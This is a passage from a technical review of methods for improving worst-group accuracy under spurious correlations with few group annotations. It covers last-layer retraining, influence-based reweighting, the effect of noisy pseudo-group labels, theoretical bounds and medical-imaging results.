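Nguyen and colleagues developed a similar method around the same time, called Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits (CROIS), which retrains the last layer with Group DRO. They showed that the annotated examples must be new to the network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% when they retrained the last layer on the same images used to learn the features, compared with 89.6% when they set aside 30% of the training set for the last layer. When the network has already memorised the images, Group DRO has few errors left to correct. The network's features for memorised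 minority examples may also differ from its features for new ones.

CROIS also worked with few annotations. With 5% of the validation set, which on CelebA includes only about nine blond men, its worst-group accuracy was 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA. Both figures are within a percentage point of SSA's with the same number of annotations.

### Is group balance really needed?

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) cast doubt on whether the group labels were responsible for the gains in worst-group accuracy. They retrained the last layer on data balanced only by class, which requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.6%, about the same as their own version of DFR (92.4%). On CelebA, however, it reached only 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR.

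Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later explained the Waterbirds result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that retraining had some special advantage over ordinary training. They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately for each stage of training. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the data for the last layer was better balanced than the data for ERM.

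The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CelebA, men are still rare among blond people after class balancing, so group annotations can help much more.

Last-layer retraining can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes lose important attributes this way. They retrained the classifier on selected features from every layer and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

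### Using annotations to weight other examples

DFR and CROIS fit the last layer only to annotated examples. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, instead fit it to unannotated examples and use the annotated ones to decide how much each of these should count. Their method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), has six steps:

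1. Set aside 10% of the training set, and train a network with ERM on the rest. Neither part needs group labels.
2. Keep the features fixed and give every set-aside example the same weight.
3. Fit the last layer to the set-aside examples using these weights.
4. Measure the loss for each group on half of the annotated set.
5. Raise the weights of examples that help the groups with high losses and lower the weights of those that harm them.
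6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 50 or 100 rounds, then keep the last layer with the best worst-group result on the other half of the annotated set.

Step 5 needs to know how a small change in one example's weight would affect a group's loss. Refitting the last layer for every example would take too long, but an *influence function* gives the answer directly. Let $\psi$ be the parameters of the last layer, $w_i$ the weight of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss. Step 3 minimises

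$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\psi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\psi\rVert^2$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, and it must stay zero when $w_i$ changes slightly and the last layer adjusts. Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ therefore gives

$$\nabla\ell_i + H\,\frac{d\psi}{dw_i}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\psi}{dw_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. If $R_g$ is the mean loss of group $g$ in the annotated set, the chain rule gives

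$$\frac{dR_g}{dw_i}=-\nabla R_g^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Suppose the last layer has a single parameter, with $H = 2$, $\nabla R_g = 0.6$ and $\nabla\ell_i = -0.5$. Raising the weight of example $i$ would increase the group's loss at a rate of 0.15, so GSR lowers the weight. If $\nabla\ell_i$ were $+0.5$, the rate would be $-0.15$ and GSR would raise the weight. With several groups, GSR averages these rates, giving more importance to groups with high losses, much as Group DRO does.

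Without the Hessian, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.5% on Waterbirds and from 78.5% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Computing it is practical only because the last layer is small. Qiao and colleagues estimate that the Hessian of a full ResNet-50 would need 2 petabytes of memory. With the last layer alone, the whole reweighting stage took 5 to 15 minutes on each of the four benchmarks.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for the three last-layer methods. All three use the entire validation set as their annotated set, while Group DRO also uses every group label in the training set.

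| Dataset | Annotated examples | DFR | CROIS | GSR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 92.9% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 88.3% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 74.7% | 77.4% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 45,180 | 70.1% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

On average, GSR was 1 point better than DFR and half a point better than Group DRO. Most of its lead over DFR comes from MultiNLI, where balancing the groups forces DFR to discard over 95% of the annotated examples in each selection. CROIS keeps them all and closes most of that gap, so influence functions probably explain only part of GSR's advantage. GSR also lost some average accuracy, with 85.9% on CivilComments compared with 89.9% for Group DRO.

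The annotated set for MultiNLI is 40% as large as the training set, and the one for CelebA has about 20,000 faces. The table therefore doesn't show how GSR would do with the few dozen annotations that BARACK-Base can work with.

### What is gained and lost

These methods never assign unannotated examples to groups, so they can't put one in the wrong group. This is useful when the right group is unclear. For example, one of the images that GSR weighted most heavily shows a waterbird against a background that mixes land and water. A group predictor would have to assign the image to the land or water group or divide it between them, whereas GSR only has to determine whether training on it helps.

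GSR can also correct for wrong class labels. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the set-aside Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because almost all the mislabelled minority images ended up with weights close to zero. Correct group labels alone would not have prevented these errors from affecting training, because a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird would be placed in a waterbird group, and Group DRO would train on the wrong class.

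All three last-layer methods, however, depend on features that ERM learned without group labels, while propagated labels can guide the training of the whole network. Qiao and colleagues tested this dependence by removing the minority groups from the data used to train the features. GSR fell from 92.9% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 78.5% to 74.2% on MultiNLI. These losses are moderate given that ERM fell to 32.6% and 9.0%, but better features would clearly have helped.

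Predicted labels are also easier to check and reuse than GSR's weights. A team can measure a predictor's recall on held-out annotated examples and pass the same labels to any robust training method. GSR's weights are specific to one set of features, and there are no true weights to compare them with.

DFR and CROIS have the strongest case on privacy because they use group information only from people who provided it. GSR has a weaker case because its weights can hint at group membership, even though it records no one's gender. It tends to give minority groups the highest weights, and on Waterbirds the five most heavily weighted images all came from those groups. In a dataset like CelebA, someone who saw a high weight on a blond person's photograph could reasonably guess that the person was a man.

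## How wrong group labels change the worst-group objective

When SSA, BARACK or another propagation method assigns an example to the wrong group, the example's loss counts toward the wrong group's mean. This affects the example's weight and which group appears to be doing worst.

Let $G$ be an example's true group and $\hat G$ its predicted group. With pseudo-labels, Group DRO minimises the largest mean loss among the pseudo-groups. Each of those means splits up by true group:

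$$E[\ell \mid \hat G = g] = \sum_{g'} P(G = g' \mid \hat G = g)\; E[\ell \mid \hat G = g,\, G = g']$$

This is always true, but the last factor is hard to work with because it depends on which members of $g'$ the predictor mislabels. It becomes simple if the errors are random within each true group. The predictor is then no more likely to mislabel a man whose hair colour the classifier gets wrong than one whose hair colour it gets right, and the last factor is just the mean loss of group $g'$. If the class is known, only blond women can wrongly join the blond men, so the mean loss of that pseudo-group is

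$$\hat L_{\text{men}} = \pi\, L_{\text{men}} + (1-\pi)\, L_{\text{women}}$$

where $\pi$ is the pseudo-group's precision. Suppose the precision is 0.5, the pseudo-group's loss is 0.10 and the women's loss is 0.04. The men's true loss must then be $(0.10 - 0.5 \times 0.04)/0.5 = 0.16$. A team that looked only at the pseudo-group would underestimate it by more than a third.

Some men also end up in the women's pseudo-group. If they make up a share $\omega$ of it, subtracting the two mixtures gives

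$$\hat L_{\text{men}} - \hat L_{\text{women}} = (\pi - \omega)\,(L_{\text{men}} - L_{\text{women}})$$

Random errors therefore shrink the apparent gap in loss between the groups, but they do not reverse it as long as men are more common in their own pseudo-group than in the women's. Under the same condition, if training brings the two pseudo-groups to the same loss, the true groups have the same loss too, however low the precision.

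Wrong labels do harm when training stops short of that point. In the example, as with randomly drawn labels, training would prioritise a non-blond group with a loss of 0.12 over the blond men. The network may also be unable to reduce the men's loss to the level of the women's. Minimising the mixture then allows the men's loss to rise if the women's falls by more, which Group DRO with true labels would not allow.

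### The precision of SSA's pseudo-groups

Precision falls when pseudo-labelling puts majority examples in the minority's pseudo-group, where they dilute the minority's loss in the group's mean. Recall falls when it puts minority examples in other groups. If it misplaces them at random, the mean loss of the remaining minority examples is unchanged, but the misplaced examples do not get the extra weight that Group DRO would have given them.

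Nam and colleagues report recall for SSA's group predictors on CelebA, but not precision. The figures below are this report's own calculations from those recalls. They assume that the recalls apply to the 906 blond men and 15,240 blond women that Nam and colleagues counted in the unannotated images. SSA eventually labels every image, whatever its confidence, so the calculations use no confidence threshold.

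| Annotations | Predictor | Men in the men's pseudo-group | Women in the men's pseudo-group | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of validation set | annotated images only | 638 | 457 | 58% |
| | fixed threshold | 692 | 183 | 79% |
| | group-wise thresholds | 757 | 747 | 50% |
| 5% of validation set | annotated images only | 622 | 564 | 52% |
| | fixed threshold | 614 | 244 | 72% |
| | group-wise thresholds | 686 | 1,113 | 38% |

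Group-wise thresholds correctly label more of the men than a fixed threshold does, but they also mislabel so many women as men that precision is about 30 points lower. One percentage point of the women's recall is 152 women, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between the two kinds of threshold.

Men make up 5.6% of all the blond faces. Their share is about nine times as high in the pseudo-group with 50% precision, and nearly seven times as high in the least precise one, at 38%. This may explain why SSA's final classifier still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when trained with the 38% pseudo-group.

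This example assumes that both blond pseudo-groups have the same total weight. With group-wise thresholds and 10% of the annotations, the men's pseudo-group has 1,504 images instead of 906. A correctly labelled image of a man therefore has 60% of the weight it would have with true labels, while one mislabelled into the women's pseudo-group of 14,642 has 6%. With the fixed threshold, a correctly labelled image of a man has slightly more weight than with true labels, but more images of men are mislabelled.

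Group DRO can compensate for low precision by raising the weight of the whole pseudo-group, provided that the pseudo-group's measured loss is still the highest. It cannot compensate for low recall this way, because men mislabelled as women receive the same group weight as the women they are grouped with. This is a reason to value recall more than precision, as SSA does when it chooses its predictor by worst-group recall.

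### How far reweighting can go

Raising the weight on the minority's pseudo-group can increase the minority's share of the weight within its class only up to the pseudo-group's precision. Even if all the weight went to the men's pseudo-group, men would make up only 38% or 50% of what the classifier trains on.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They propose that a set of groups is useful for training if reweighting the groups can bring the training distribution close to the unbiased test distribution. They measure the remaining distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

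Alloula and colleagues based their experiments on a real case in which a chest X-ray classifier did better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the gap came from chest drains and wires, which appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images. In their simplified version, the spurious correlation fails for 5% of one subgroup and 20% of the other. Even if every subgroup label is correct, no weighting of the two subgroups can raise the share of examples where it fails above 20%, while the test data has 50%. Some groupings gave worse results than ordinary training.

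By this standard, SSA's pseudo-group with 50% purity is just pure enough for some weighting to make men half of the blond faces. The pseudo-group with 38% purity falls short of that, but it allows far more correction than grouping by sex did in the X-ray case.

### Random noise in practice

Many robust methods give all groups equal weight instead of searching for the worst one. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, worked out what random errors do to this kind of balancing. They consider two minority groups that each make up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and two majority groups that each make up $1/2 - \pi_0$. Each example's attribute label is wrong with probability $p$. The apparent share of each minority group is then

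$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right)$$

After balancing the four pseudo-groups, the true share of each minority group is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)}$$

The first term is a quarter of the minority pseudo-group's precision. The second comes from minority examples assigned to a majority pseudo-group and is usually tiny. If each minority group is 2.5% of the data, balancing with perfect labels raises its share to 25%. With 5% of the labels wrong, the share reaches only 12.6%. It drops to 8.2% with 10% wrong and to 4.7% with 20% wrong. With 50% wrong, the labels are no better than chance and the share stays at 2.5%.

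Stromberg and colleagues also prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily to the level of ERM as $p$ rises to one half. The proof assumes that the classifier is linear with squared loss and that every group's features have a symmetric distribution of the same shape. The direction of the result does not depend on these assumptions, because balancing random groups does not change the makeup of the data.

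They then added random errors to real group labels and retrained a network's last layer with DFR's balanced selections, using half of the CelebA validation set. The precision column is calculated from the validation set's 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women.

| Wrong gender labels | Precision for blond men | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 55% | 83.8% |
| 10% | 36% | 79.2% |
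| 15% | 26% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 77.3% |

An error rate of 5% almost halves the precision and lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. Most of the loss occurs by the time the error rate reaches 10%, and the differences at higher rates are smaller than the standard deviations of 2 to 4 points. On Waterbirds, error rates of up to 20% made no difference, because random mixing cannot unbalance a validation set whose backgrounds are already balanced.

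Stromberg and colleagues conclude that anyone worried about wrong group labels should ignore the labels. Their own method, which treats the mistakes of a heavily restricted classifier as the minority, did better on CelebA once 10% of the labels were wrong. That advice seems too strong for propagated labels. SSA did much better at 38% precision than last-layer retraining at 36%. SSA trained a whole network on several hundred correctly grouped images of blond men, while the retrained layer had about 80. It also used Group DRO, which, unlike balancing, could raise the weight of a diluted group.

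### Precision against recall

Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that recall matters more. His method uses no group annotations. It trains an ERM model on Waterbirds until it fits the training data, blurs every training image, and checks whether the predicted class changes. The idea is that the model recognises typical images by their background, which survives blurring, but has memorised fine details of the atypical ones. Images whose prediction changes become the minority pseudo-group of their class, and a second model trains on equal numbers from each pseudo-group.

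The blur test found 70.4% of the minority images, but only 36.6% of the images it flagged were minority images. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same training used true groups. Kumar argues that giving a majority image extra weight does little damage, while failing to give a minority image extra weight does a lot.

His results by group are less favourable to that argument. Recall was almost the same for the two minority groups, but the counts imply a precision of about 51% for waterbirds on land and 34% for landbirds on water:

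| Group | Recall | Precision | Accuracy, pseudo-groups | Accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 51% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 34% | 81.0% | 89.7% |

The group with the lower precision lost 8.7 points compared with true labels, and the other lost 5.0. We would expect this if precision mattered too, but the evidence is weak because the groups differ in other ways and Kumar ran the experiment only once, on one dataset.

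*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) argues that pseudo-groups need both high precision and sufficient recall. In one experiment, 249 of 55,000 training examples belonged to the minority, and a threshold controlled how many examples entered its pseudo-group. At the strictest setting, about 28 examples entered, all from the minority, but recall was below 20%. Loosening the threshold to about 165 examples added variety while keeping precision close to 100%, and the method then worked best with a milder bias correction. At 550 examples, precision fell below 40%, and a stronger correction worked best again. Like a higher group weight in Group DRO, a stronger correction partly compensates for a pseudo-group diluted with majority examples.

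### The general bound

The mixture formula depends on random errors. Sohoni and colleagues prove a bound for BARACK that holds for any kind of error. Let $r$ be the predictor's error rate on the group where it does worst, $q$ the share of the rarest group, and $n$ the number of training examples. The loss can take values from 0 to $B$. The argument goes as follows:

1. At most a share $r$ of all examples can enter a given pseudo-group wrongly, while at least $(1-r)q$ enter it correctly. Outsiders therefore make up at most $r/(q(1-r))$ of the pseudo-group.
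2. Outsiders can have any loss up to $B$, and so can the members that are missing. The mean loss of a pseudo-group can differ from that of the true group by at most $3B \min\{r/(q(1-r)),\, 1\}$.
3. The rarest pseudo-group has roughly $qn$ training examples, so its mean on the training set differs from its mean on new data by about $1/\sqrt{qn}$.
4. If every group's loss is off by at most $\epsilon$, the classifier that minimises the distorted maximum has a true worst-group loss at most $2\epsilon$ above the best possible.

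With high probability, the final classifier therefore satisfies

$$L_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; L^*_{\text{worst}} + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $L^*_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest worst-group loss that any classifier of the chosen type can reach, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound needs no assumption about what the groups look like. Its first term doubles if the rarest group is half as common.

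On CelebA, though, the bound is too large to be useful. SSA's predictor with 10% of the annotations has $r = 0.164$, and blond men are a share $q = 0.0085$ of the data, so $r/q$ is about 19. The minimum in step 2 is then 1, and the bound on the difference is $3B$, even though the two numbers can differ by at most $B$. To get the total distortion in step 4 below $B$, the predictor's error rate would have to be under 0.14% in every group, which allows one mistake among the 1,387 blond men. BARACK's own predictors, with 32 annotated images per group, have $r/q$ ratios between 7 on Waterbirds and 57 on U-CIFAR10. The sampling term is small by comparison, at about 0.03 on CelebA.

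Most of the excess comes from step 1, which allows for a share $r$ of every other group to be mislabelled as blond men. In reality, non-blond people cannot be mislabelled this way, because the class is known, and only 4.9% of blond women are. Blond women make up about 50% of the people labelled as blond men.

The bounds that Sohoni and colleagues give for supervised and semi-supervised predictors are loose in the same way. With 1,000 of 100,000 examples annotated, they are 3.7 and 0.49 respectively for CelebA's rarest group. Group DRO run on the $m$ annotated examples alone, without propagation, has a bound of order $1/\sqrt{qm}$, which is only 0.34 here.

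Training with the unannotated images gave higher worst-group accuracy on all four of BARACK's datasets, although the theory, taken literally, implies that they should be discarded. On U-MNIST with 32 annotated images per group, for instance, Group DRO on the annotated images alone had a worst-group accuracy of 85.4%, while BARACK-Base reached 96.9%.

Sohoni and colleagues also consider the case where no one could identify every group perfectly. Pseudo-labels drawn at random from the exact group probabilities preserve each group's mean loss, just as exact soft labels do in PG-DRO. Suppose 100 blond faces look identical and ten of them are men. About ten faces get the label "man" and only one of those is a man, so precision is 10%. But the classifier has the same loss on all 100 faces, so the wrong labels don't change the group's mean loss. Low precision does harm only when the wrongly included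 examples have different losses from the group's true members.

### The guarantee against ERM

A more useful result compares BARACK with ERM. Sohoni and colleagues first show how poorly ERM can do on the worst group, using a dataset in which every input is identical and each class is its own group. With two classes, one of which makes up 1% of the data, a classifier minimizes its worst-group loss by giving each class a probability of 50%, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. ERM gives the rare class a probability of 1%, so its loss on that class is 4.6.

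If the predictor's errors are random within each true group, Sohoni and colleagues prove that BARACK's worst-group loss is no higher than that of the best average-loss classifier, apart from a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{qn}$. The proof writes the loss of each pseudo-group as

$$(1-a)\,L_g + a\,L_{\text{avg}}, \qquad a = \frac{P(G \ne g \mid \hat G = g)}{P(G \ne g)}$$

With two groups, this is a rearrangement of the earlier mixture. When precision is perfect, $a$ is zero and the objective is Group DRO's. As the labels become less informative, $a$ rises to one and the objective becomes the ordinary average loss, as in ERM. Uninformative labels therefore remove the benefit of robust training, but they do not make the result worse than ERM's.

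The formula treats the examples wrongly placed in a pseudo-group as a random sample of everyone else in the data. With only two groups, this follows from random errors. With four groups and known class labels, everyone wrongly placed in the blond-male pseudo-group is a blond woman, and blond women make up 14% of the people who are not blond men. The second term should then be the blond women's loss rather than the overall average, so the proof does not fully cover BARACK's own benchmarks. The general point still seems sound, since a blond pseudo-group that is 50% men gives blond men much more weight than they get under ERM, where they are 5.6% of blond faces.

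### A bound from the distance between groups

Research on fairness offers a sharper way to handle errors that may not be random. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) show that if a classifier meets a fairness limit on a noisy group, it can exceed that limit on the true group by at most $\gamma$, the total variation distance between the distributions of the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound holds for any measure that varies by at most 1 between examples, such as an error rate.

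For a true group and a pseudo-group drawn from the same set of images, the distance has a simple form:

$$\gamma = 1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})$$

With 10% of the annotations, this bound is 0.24 for SSA's blond men with a fixed threshold and 0.50 with group-wise thresholds. Both values are below 1, unlike those of $r/q$, so the bound is informative. By this bound, the fixed threshold is better, although group-wise thresholds give higher recall.

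Precision is often unknown, so Wang and colleagues add a shortcut. If the noisy group is the same size as the true one, $\gamma$ is at most one minus recall, the share of true members that the noisy group misses. SSA's pseudo-group for men fails this condition because it is 66% larger than the true group, and the shortcut would give 0.16 when the distance is really 0.50. A team could check for this problem by comparing each pseudo-group's share of the data with that group's share of a random annotated sample.

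Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong group labels on census and credit records by moving 10% to 50% of people to a random wrong group. They trained classifiers to satisfy a fairness limit on the noisy groups. The more labels were wrong, the further the classifiers exceeded the limit on the true groups. The classifiers still met the limit on the noisy groups, and their overall error rates stayed close to those of classifiers trained with true groups, so a team that had only the noisy labels could not have detected the problem from either measure.

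Two alternative methods met the limit on the true groups on average at every noise level. The first guards against every distribution within a distance $\gamma$ of the noisy group, and the second against every group assignment that fits the known error rates. Both had higher overall error rates than trusting the labels, and the first generally had the highest. Wang and colleagues attribute the first method's higher error to its loose shortcut, which makes it guard against errors much worse than the real ones.

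How far a pseudo-group's error rate is from the true group's depends on which people the group predictor mislabels. SSA's pseudo-group for blond men has 50% precision. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 10% of this pseudo-group and 4% of blond women. If the predictor's errors are random, the true error rate for blond men is 16%. The total variation bound allows up to 60%, but counting people lowers the limit to 33%. In that worst case, all 150 mistakes in the pseudo-group are men, and the classifier also misclassifies all 149 blond men missing from it, which makes 299 of 906. The true rate could therefore be about twice the random-error estimate if the men whom the predictor misses are the same ones the classifier gets wrong.

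## Whether prediction errors behave like random noise

Random errors only dilute a pseudo-group, but a real group predictor makes mistakes on particular images. If those images are also hard for the classifier, the minority pseudo-group loses the examples that are most important for robust training.

Suppose a dataset has 100 blond men. A classifier gets 10% of 60 easy photographs wrong and 60% of 40 hard ones, so its true error rate for the group is 30%. Three group predictors each find 70 of the men, but miss different ones:

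| Men the predictor misses | Easy men found | Hard men found | Error rate among the men found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30% |
| 30 hard ones | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 30 easy ones | 30 | 40 | 39% |

Recall is 70% in every case. If the predictor misses hard cases, performance on the men appears fairly good, and most of the hard photographs get only the women's group weight. If it misses easy cases, performance on the men appears worse than it is, and every hard photograph gets the extra weight. Errors with a pattern can therefore do more or less harm than random ones, depending on whether the same images confuse both models.

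*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) formalises a similar idea for predicted attributes used in fairness constraints. Roughly, a predicted attribute is multiaccurate over a collection of sets if its average matches the true attribute's average in each set. For a constraint that equalises error rates, each set contains the examples that one candidate classifier gets wrong. If a classifier misclassifies 50 blond faces and 20 of them are men, the attribute predictor should label 20 of those 50 as men, though not necessarily the right 20. This would be hard to check with a few dozen annotated images, because a classifier would get very few of them wrong.

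### BARACK's flipping test

Sohoni and colleagues tested whether it matters which images a predictor mislabels. For each trained predictor, they computed the confusion matrix, a table of how many examples from each true group the predictor assigned to each group. They then flipped randomly chosen true group labels until the errors matched that table, ran Group DRO on the flipped labels, and compared the result with BARACK's. Both sets of labels have the same recall and precision, but the errors in the flipped set are random within each group.

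Averaged over five random seeds, the real predictions and the flipped labels led to similar final worst-group accuracies in most settings. The exception was U-MNIST with few annotated images, where the real predictions led to lower accuracy, though the gap shrank as the number of annotations grew. Sohoni and colleagues don't explain this exception, but badly written digits are a plausible cause. A predictor trained on only eight examples of each digit may misclassify a distorted 8 as a 9, and the final classifier may confuse the same 8 with a 3, which belongs to the other class.

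The test slightly favours BARACK because the runs with flipped labels reused the training settings chosen for BARACK's pseudo-labels instead of being tuned separately. BARACK generally performed slightly better, which Sohoni and colleagues suggest may be due to the reused settings. The tuning advantage could hide a small amount of harm from patterned errors. The real errors may also have been slightly less harmful than random ones, for example if the predictor mostly mislabelled easy cases.

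In Jung and colleagues' comparison on UTKFace, by contrast, random errors did much less harm than a real predictor's. But their predictor did not take the class as input, and they measured a fairness gap instead of worst-group accuracy. If they matched the random labels to the predicted ones only on overall accuracy, the two sets could also have differed in which groups were mistaken for which. The two results don't contradict each other, but together they make it risky to assume that errors will be harmless on a new dataset.

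### Why missing a third of the airplanes did little harm

BARACK's most surprising result is on U-CIFAR10. With 32 annotated images per group, the predictor's recall on airplanes was 67.9%, or about 139 of the 204 in the training set. The images it labelled as airplanes may also have been mostly other vehicles, since there were 11,964 of these and mislabelling only 2% of them would add 239 images. Yet the final classifier's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 88.4% for ERM and 97.0% for Group DRO with every true group label.

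Sohoni and colleagues explain this by their guarantee for random errors, under which BARACK should do at least about as well as ERM. Another, more specific reason may be that the predictor is given the class, so it can only confuse an airplane with another vehicle. The final classifier has to separate vehicles from animals, so the airplanes it misclassifies are probably those that look like birds. An airplane that looks like a ship is not especially likely to also look like a bird. If so, the two models err on different images, and the predictor's errors are close to random with respect to the classifier's.

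Errors in predicting a spurious attribute can follow a clear pattern and still do little harm. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) examined the mistakes of GIC, a method that infers groups by comparing the training data with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. On CelebA, 91.7% of the misclassified examples were short-haired women labelled as men, and the other 8.3% were long-haired men labelled as women. GIC does not learn from annotated groups, but a supervised predictor could easily make the same mistakes.

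A blond man with long hair looks more like the blond women who make up most of his class, so a classifier that relies on gender probably recognises him as blond. Leaving him out of the men's pseudo-group therefore does little harm. A blond woman with short hair may be hard for that classifier, so the extra weight she gets in the men's pseudo-group could even help. A dark or blurred photograph, however, hides both gender and hair colour, so it could lead both models to make mistakes. Neither paper measured how common each kind of error is.

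### SpurCon on medical images

Medical scans are a harder test than photos of birds and celebrities. Nadir and colleagues' training method, SpurCon, uses attribute labels from Pick-and-Predict, which gives each image the attribute of its nearest prototype. SpurCon freezes the image encoder and trains a small network on top to move the embeddings of same-class images closer together. It does this most strongly for two images of the same patient that share a class but differ in the predicted attribute, such as scans of a collapsed lung with and without a chest tube. A logistic regression then classifies the resulting embeddings.

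The table gives worst-group accuracy. Contrastive Adapters, a 2022 method, also trains a small network on frozen features, but infers the groups without annotations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the encoder's embeddings | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, reweighted by Pick-and-Predict's groups | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 84.5% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
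| DFR, with groups inferred as in Contrastive Adapters | 82.2% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Contrastive Adapters | 77.7% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

On the medical datasets, most of the improvement comes from the predicted groups. Giving more weight to images from rare pseudo-groups doubles the plain regression's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert and raises it from zero to 58.6% on ISIC. SpurCon's training adds another 2.0 points on CheXpert and 6.4 on ISIC. The comparison with DFR is less informative because DFR had to rely on inferred groups here.

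The zero on ISIC comes from a regression with 98.2% average accuracy. Fewer than 2% of the test images show malignant lesions, so a model can miss nearly all of them and still have a high average. SpurCon's average accuracy is lower, at 80.3%. Its worst-group result is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across runs. The smallest test group, malignant lesions photographed with a ruler, has only 27 images, so each image changes that group's accuracy by 3.7 points.

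### A high AUC with more than half a group missing

None of the runs in the table used the true device or ruler labels for training, so the table doesn't show how much the wrong predictions reduced accuracy. Nadir and colleagues do list the predicted and true group sizes, which put limits on how good the predictions can be. The table below combines the training and validation sets. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung.

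| Dataset | Group | True size | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | no finding, no device | 17,271 | 17,148 |
| | no finding, device | 221 | 344 |
| | pneumothorax, no device | 690 | 307 |
| | pneumothorax, device | 16,018 | 16,401 |
| ISIC 2020 | benign, no ruler | 22,617 | 21,683 |
| | benign, ruler | 3,264 | 4,198 |
| | malignant, no ruler | 352 | 307 |
| | malignant, ruler | 114 | 159 |

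Pick-and-Predict labels only 307 scans as "pneumothorax, no device", although 690 scans belong to that group. Its recall on the group is therefore at most 44%, despite an AUC of 97.3%. This limit is this report's inference from the group sizes, as Nadir and colleagues do not report recall.

The problem barely lowers the AUC because the 690 scans make up only 3.8% of all scans without a device. Even if the scores ranked scans from this group correctly against scans with a device only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing, the AUC would still be 97.3% if every other scan were ranked perfectly.

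The mistakes also depend strongly on the class. Pick-and-Predict gave the label "device" to at least 56% of the pneumothorax scans without one, but to at most 2% of the scans with no finding and no device. One likely reason is that its prototypes do not depend on the class. Nearly all the pneumothorax patients in this dataset have a device, so the encoder may represent a collapsed lung and a chest tube in similar ways. Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, because software extracts CheXpert's labels from radiologists' reports, which may not mention every device.

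Reweighting by these labels still doubled worst-group accuracy compared with plain regression. If the predictor mistakes a large, obvious collapse for a sign of a tube, the scans it misses show the clearest disease, and the classifier may classify them easily. The sizes alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which scans are in the pseudo-group.

On ISIC, the predicted sizes are closer to the true ones, although the AUC is only 80.9%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the sizes can be similar even when many labels are wrong. The sizes do show that at least 45 of the 159 images labelled as malignant with a ruler are mislabelled, so precision for that group is at most 72%.

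### Adding errors at random

Nadir and colleagues also tested SpurCon's tolerance for errors on ISIC by flipping 10% or 20% of the ruler labels within every group. They flipped labels either in the expert's 40 annotations, before computing the prototypes, or among the labels that Pick-and-Predict had assigned to the other images.

| Added errors | Worst-group accuracy, wrong expert annotations | Worst-group accuracy, wrong propagated labels |
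|---|---|---|
| none | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 54.7% |

Wrong expert annotations do less damage because each prototype is an average. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average embeddings of images with and without a ruler. If a share $p$ of the annotations in every group is wrong, the prototypes become, on average,

$$\mu_1' = (1-p)\,\mu_1 + p\,\mu_0, \qquad \mu_0' = (1-p)\,\mu_0 + p\,\mu_1$$

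and the difference between them is

$$\mu_1' - \mu_0' = (1-2p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

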